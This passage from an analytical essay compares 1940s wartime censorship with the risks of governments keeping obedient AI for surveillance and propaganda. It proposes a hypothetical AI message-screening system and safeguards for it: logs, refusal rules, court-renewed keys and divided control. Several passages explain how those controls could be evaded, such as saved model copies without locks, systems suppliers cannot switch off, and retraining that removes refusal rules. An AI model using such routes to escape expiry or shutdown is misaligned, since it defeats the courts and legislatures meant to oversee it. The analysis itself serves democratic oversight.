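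Ukrainians trust the programme less than they did in 2023. *Телемарафон отримає ще 100 млн грн попри економію бюджетних коштів* (Статус, 2026), a report from a Ukrainian business news site, cites polls in which 48 per cent trusted it in 2023, 36 per cent in 2024 and 37 per cent in 2025. It still reached 10.5 million people in October 2026, or 42.6 per cent of the television audience, and 3.1 million on an average day, more than any other channel, according to *Понад 13 мільйонів контактів щодня* (Бойко, 2026). These figures are flattering, and 1+1, one of the participating channels, also published the report. Viewers who do not trust the programme may watch it for air-raid news and official announcements, or because several channels carry it.

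The arrangement loosened in May 2024, when Suspilne left to run its own news, but a state enterprise for foreign broadcasting still pays the channels. In April 2026 it signed contracts worth 638 million hryvnias for the year. In October it added 75 million, with another 25 million expected, Статус reported, although the government had postponed some construction spending in September because foreign aid was late. The commercial channels now depend partly on these payments, so they are the kind of client that Higgs expected to resist cuts when a crisis ends.

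## Whether governments could give up obedient AI in the same way

The British and American governments had practical reasons to stop controlling opinion in 1945. The work required thousands of people and the co-operation of independent editors. Legislators could see most of the spending, many officials had careers to go back to, and everyone knew when the war had ended. Obedient AI would weaken some of these conditions much more than others.

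Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda with AI are "bright red lines" that democracies should not cross (quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*). He would accept similar tools against foreign autocracies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Anthropic also sells AI to the American government, so Amodei has a commercial interest in where those lines are drawn.

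### Staff who could object or leak

Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to be inhumane beyond a certain point. He says AI would remove that limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leaders with loyal automated bureaucracies could rely on a much smaller group of supporters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that a government that depends on the people who staff its police, intelligence services and armies cannot do too much harm to the part of the population they come from.

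If AI had done 99 per cent of the work of the 14,462 people in the Office of Censorship, about 145 people could have done the rest, few enough for a government to choose them for their loyalty.

The wartime record gives this argument only partial support. The censors did not rebel, presumably because most of them thought the work was necessary. The telegraph companies feared that their employees' union would expose the copying of telegrams, but the copying went on for thirty years anyway. The number of people involved may have affected whether the work stayed secret more than whether anyone refused to do it. An AI system with a handful of operators would be closer in staff size to Britain's English Desk, which stayed hidden for decades, than to Price's office.

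*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often expect human subordinates to question illegal or unethical orders, or even override them. Chatbots do something similar when they decline requests that break their providers' rules. But a provider can change those rules, and an obedient system, by definition, would have only the rules its controllers wanted.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that AI would be loyal. Software cannot fear prison, so a state cannot deter it as it deters people, and AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime. On this view, AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the long run. This gives ministers a good reason to hesitate before relying on AI, but it offers the public little protection. Officials usually object because an order is wrong, whereas a faulty system could censor more than ministers asked for as easily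 as less.

Engineers would still have to maintain the system, and officials would still have to act on its results. Any of them could talk to a journalist, though there would be fewer people involved and each would be easier to identify.

### Editors, and the companies that replace them

Price's codes depended on agreement from nearly every editor. If the government asked 1,000 editors to withhold a story for political reasons, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be less than one in 20,000.

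AI could reduce this dependence by screening messages as people send them and by addressing citizens directly, without newspapers. According to The Decoder, Amodei's worries include propaganda tailored to an individual over several years. The US Army's film experiments did not test this kind of propaganda, so their weak results are a poor guide to how well it would work.

The government would still need the companies that carry people's messages and, unless it built its own AI, a company to supply one. But it would need only one AI supplier to agree. If there were five suppliers, each 80 per cent likely to refuse, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would agree.

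The closest real test is a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms barred using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

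The refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI and xAI, had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. The disputed restrictions also did not cover propaganda, although Amodei considers mass domestic propaganda as illegitimate as mass surveillance.

The courts have disagreed about how far the government may punish such a refusal. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for protected speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it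 considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

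Anthropic has held out much longer than the telegraph company ITT, which gave in to the Army within three days in August 1945. But the Army approached ITT in secret, whereas Anthropic refused in public and could go to court. An AI company that received a secret request today might give in more as ITT did.

### A budget that legislators could cut

Congress could cut OWI's domestic work in 1943 because its funding was listed separately. With AI, the same work could be cheap enough to include in a larger contract without a separate listing. If screening a message cost a hundredth of a cent, screening a billion a day would cost $36.5 million a year, far less than the Office of Censorship's 1943 budget after adjusting for inflation.

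Governments also buy AI for many purposes at once. The Decoder describes an American defence contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to develop advanced AI for national security. A member of Congress who objected to one use of such a system might have to vote against all its other uses too. British MPs had the same problem with the Defence Regulations.

Legislators could still ban spending on a particular purpose, as Congress did with OWI's pamphlets. This would work better for AI than cutting the total budget, because even a small sum could pay for a great deal of propaganda. But breaches would be harder to detect than they were with pamphlets, because someone would have to inspect the AI system to find out what officials were asking it to do.

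### Officials with careers to return to

Most of Price's censors came from other careers and had little reason to want censorship to continue. The people running an AI system would more likely be permanent technical staff or contractors, whose firms would profit from renewal. Higgs thought beneficiaries like these made wartime programmes hard to cut.

A government might also come to depend on the system for harmless work. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) argues that giving AI tasks that demand skill and judgement erodes the expertise that institutions have built up. Suppose a ministry used the same system to censor messages and to answer the public's questions about rationing. By the end of the war it might have nobody left who could answer the questions, and so would have a respectable reason to keep the system.

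Other writers expect AI to spread too slowly for governments to become dependent so soon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* found that the use of AI lags decades behind invention in many fields where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but, in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. If government offices adopt AI that slowly, they will keep their experienced staff for a long time, and legislators will have time to write rules.

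This argument is strongest where an organisation suffers for its own mistakes. A hospital has to face the family of a patient whose sepsis it missed, but a wartime censor usually doesn't have to answer for delaying a harmless message. War also makes governments less patient. The Pentagon declared in a January 2026 strategy, quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Slow adoption is therefore less reassuring in the kind of emergency that produced the MOI than it is in peacetime.

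### A recognisable end

Japan's surrender gave Truman a clear moment to give up wartime propaganda powers. AI would not change how wars between states end, so a government that had adopted obedient AI for such a war would have a similar moment to give it up. An emergency over hostile propaganda or cyberattacks would be different, because nobody could declare that the attacks were over. AI may make such emergencies more common by making the attacks cheaper.

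The Knight First Amendment Institute's other essay on the subject, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, favours making society more resilient over giving governments extraordinary powers. A country whose voters and networks could withstand such attacks would need fewer emergency powers, and so would have fewer to give up later. But the essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds detailed plans for building advanced AI but little discussion of how to prepare society for it.

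### A wartime screening system

In a hypothetical democracy at war, parliament lets the government use AI to screen private messages for military secrets until a year after the fighting ends. Phone and internet companies send a copy of every message to a government data centre and wait a moment for a decision. The AI passes most messages and holds back any that look suspicious. Two hundred officials check these and either release or block them. The data centre is on a closed network with no internet connection.

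Suppose people send 100 million messages a day, and 100 of them contain a secret. The AI catches 90 of those but also wrongly holds one in every thousand harmless messages, or about 100,000. Each official has to check about 500 held messages a day, at roughly a minute each.

When the war ends and nobody is sending secrets, the system holds about 100,000 messages a day instead of 100,090. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that it was still stopping 100,000 suspicious messages a day. Only the officials who checked the messages would know that the number of real secrets had fallen from 90 to none, and parliament would need that figure before it voted on any extension.

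Parliament could end the system by letting the law expire, a minister could order it to stop, or a court might rule against it. The company that supplied the AI would have much less control. Anthropic has argued that it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, testified that the company could not remotely access the Pentagon's closed system and had no kill switch. The appeals court replied that the Pentagon could not use AI "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic still shaped each new version through training.

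A supplier could stop providing new versions but could not switch off the one already installed, which might screen messages well enough for years. The phone and internet companies could stop the screening at once by withholding the messages. The telegraph companies had the same power over SHAMROCK, but only one used it, and not until 1972.

In 1945 anyone could see press censorship end, because newspapers began printing what they had withheld. In this case people would notice that messages no longer went missing. They could not tell whether the AI was still reading them, since a message looks the same to its recipient either way. Inspectors would have to check what remained:

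| What could remain | How inspectors could check | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the phone and internet companies | Visit each company and confirm that it has removed the equipment | Screening could resume at once |
| The AI model | Search known computers, though a copy could be anywhere | A later government could skip months of development |
| Stored messages and lists of suspects | Search known computers, with the same difficulty | Officials could investigate people for what they wrote during the war |
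| Officials' skills and written instructions | Compare staff lists and job titles before and after | A new office could avoid the old one's mistakes |

The biggest difference from 1945 is that a government could save an obedient AI model. The Office of Censorship took about fourteen months to reach its full size, and its staff scattered when it closed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies. A democracy could also keep a copy as a standby power, at almost no cost and without a headquarters or designated censors for a journalist to find.

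Deleting the stored messages might not help much either. Amodei's later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that American authorities may buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. He wants Congress to close this gap. Until it does, officials could run a saved model on purchased data after the wartime law had expired, without asking the legislature for a new power.

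### Logs, refusals, expiry dates and divided control

Software can record every instruction that officials give it, so in this respect AI could be easier to supervise than SHAMROCK, which relied on unwritten agreements, or the French ministers' telephone calls. But an outside body would have to keep the log of instructions, because an agency's own account of its records can be wrong, as the NSA's was. The log should also leave out any private messages the instructions concern, or it would become another archive of private correspondence.

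A refusal rule would make the AI decline certain tasks whoever asked. The AI in the screening system, for example, could refuse to search for criticism of ministers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the judges' observation that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. Such a rule applies equally to every copy of a model, while thousands of human censors could not be counted on to apply it equally. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove the rule from every copy at once, whereas a minister in 1943 would have had to win over the censors one by one.

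It is also unclear why a private company should decide what an elected government may do. The appeals court's majority wrote that balancing the competing risks was a job for the President and the Secretary of War. Amodei partly concedes the point, since he thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. According to The Decoder, he accepts that the American constitution already forbids mass surveillance, but he wants new laws or even a constitutional amendment to cover what AI makes possible. A refusal rule passed by a legislature would answer the objection better than one in a supplier's contract, and it would bind every supplier.

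Legislators may renew expiry dates by habit, as they may with any sunset clause. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommends combining sunset clauses with requirements to gather data on whether a law is working. He was writing about laws that regulate AI companies, but a vote on renewing the screening system would need the same kind of evidence. An AI system could also be built to expire without relying on officials to shut it down. It could require a new electronic key from a court every month and stop working if the court did nothing, although a copy made without this lock would keep working.

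Amodei suggests that a court or legal review panel could control an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and that designers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. He also proposes that anyone facing government action should have access to AI as capable as the government's. That would help someone the screening system had wrongly accused, but not someone who never learned that officials had read their messages.

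Dividing control works only if the bodies that share it have reasons to disagree. OWI and the Office of Censorship were separate agencies, yet together they influenced film scripts. In the screening system, the most useful division would leave phone and internet companies in control of the supply of messages and require them to cut it off when the law expired. A hidden copy of the model would then have no new messages to read, and restarting the screening would take the help of several companies.

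Denying an AI system access to people's messages would do little to stop propaganda, because it can write persuasive material without them. A wartime government that built a system to influence foreigners, as Amodei would allow, could use it on its own voters by changing its instructions and the language it wrote in. The Voice of America's wartime transmitters and foreign-language staff were much harder to redirect at Americans.
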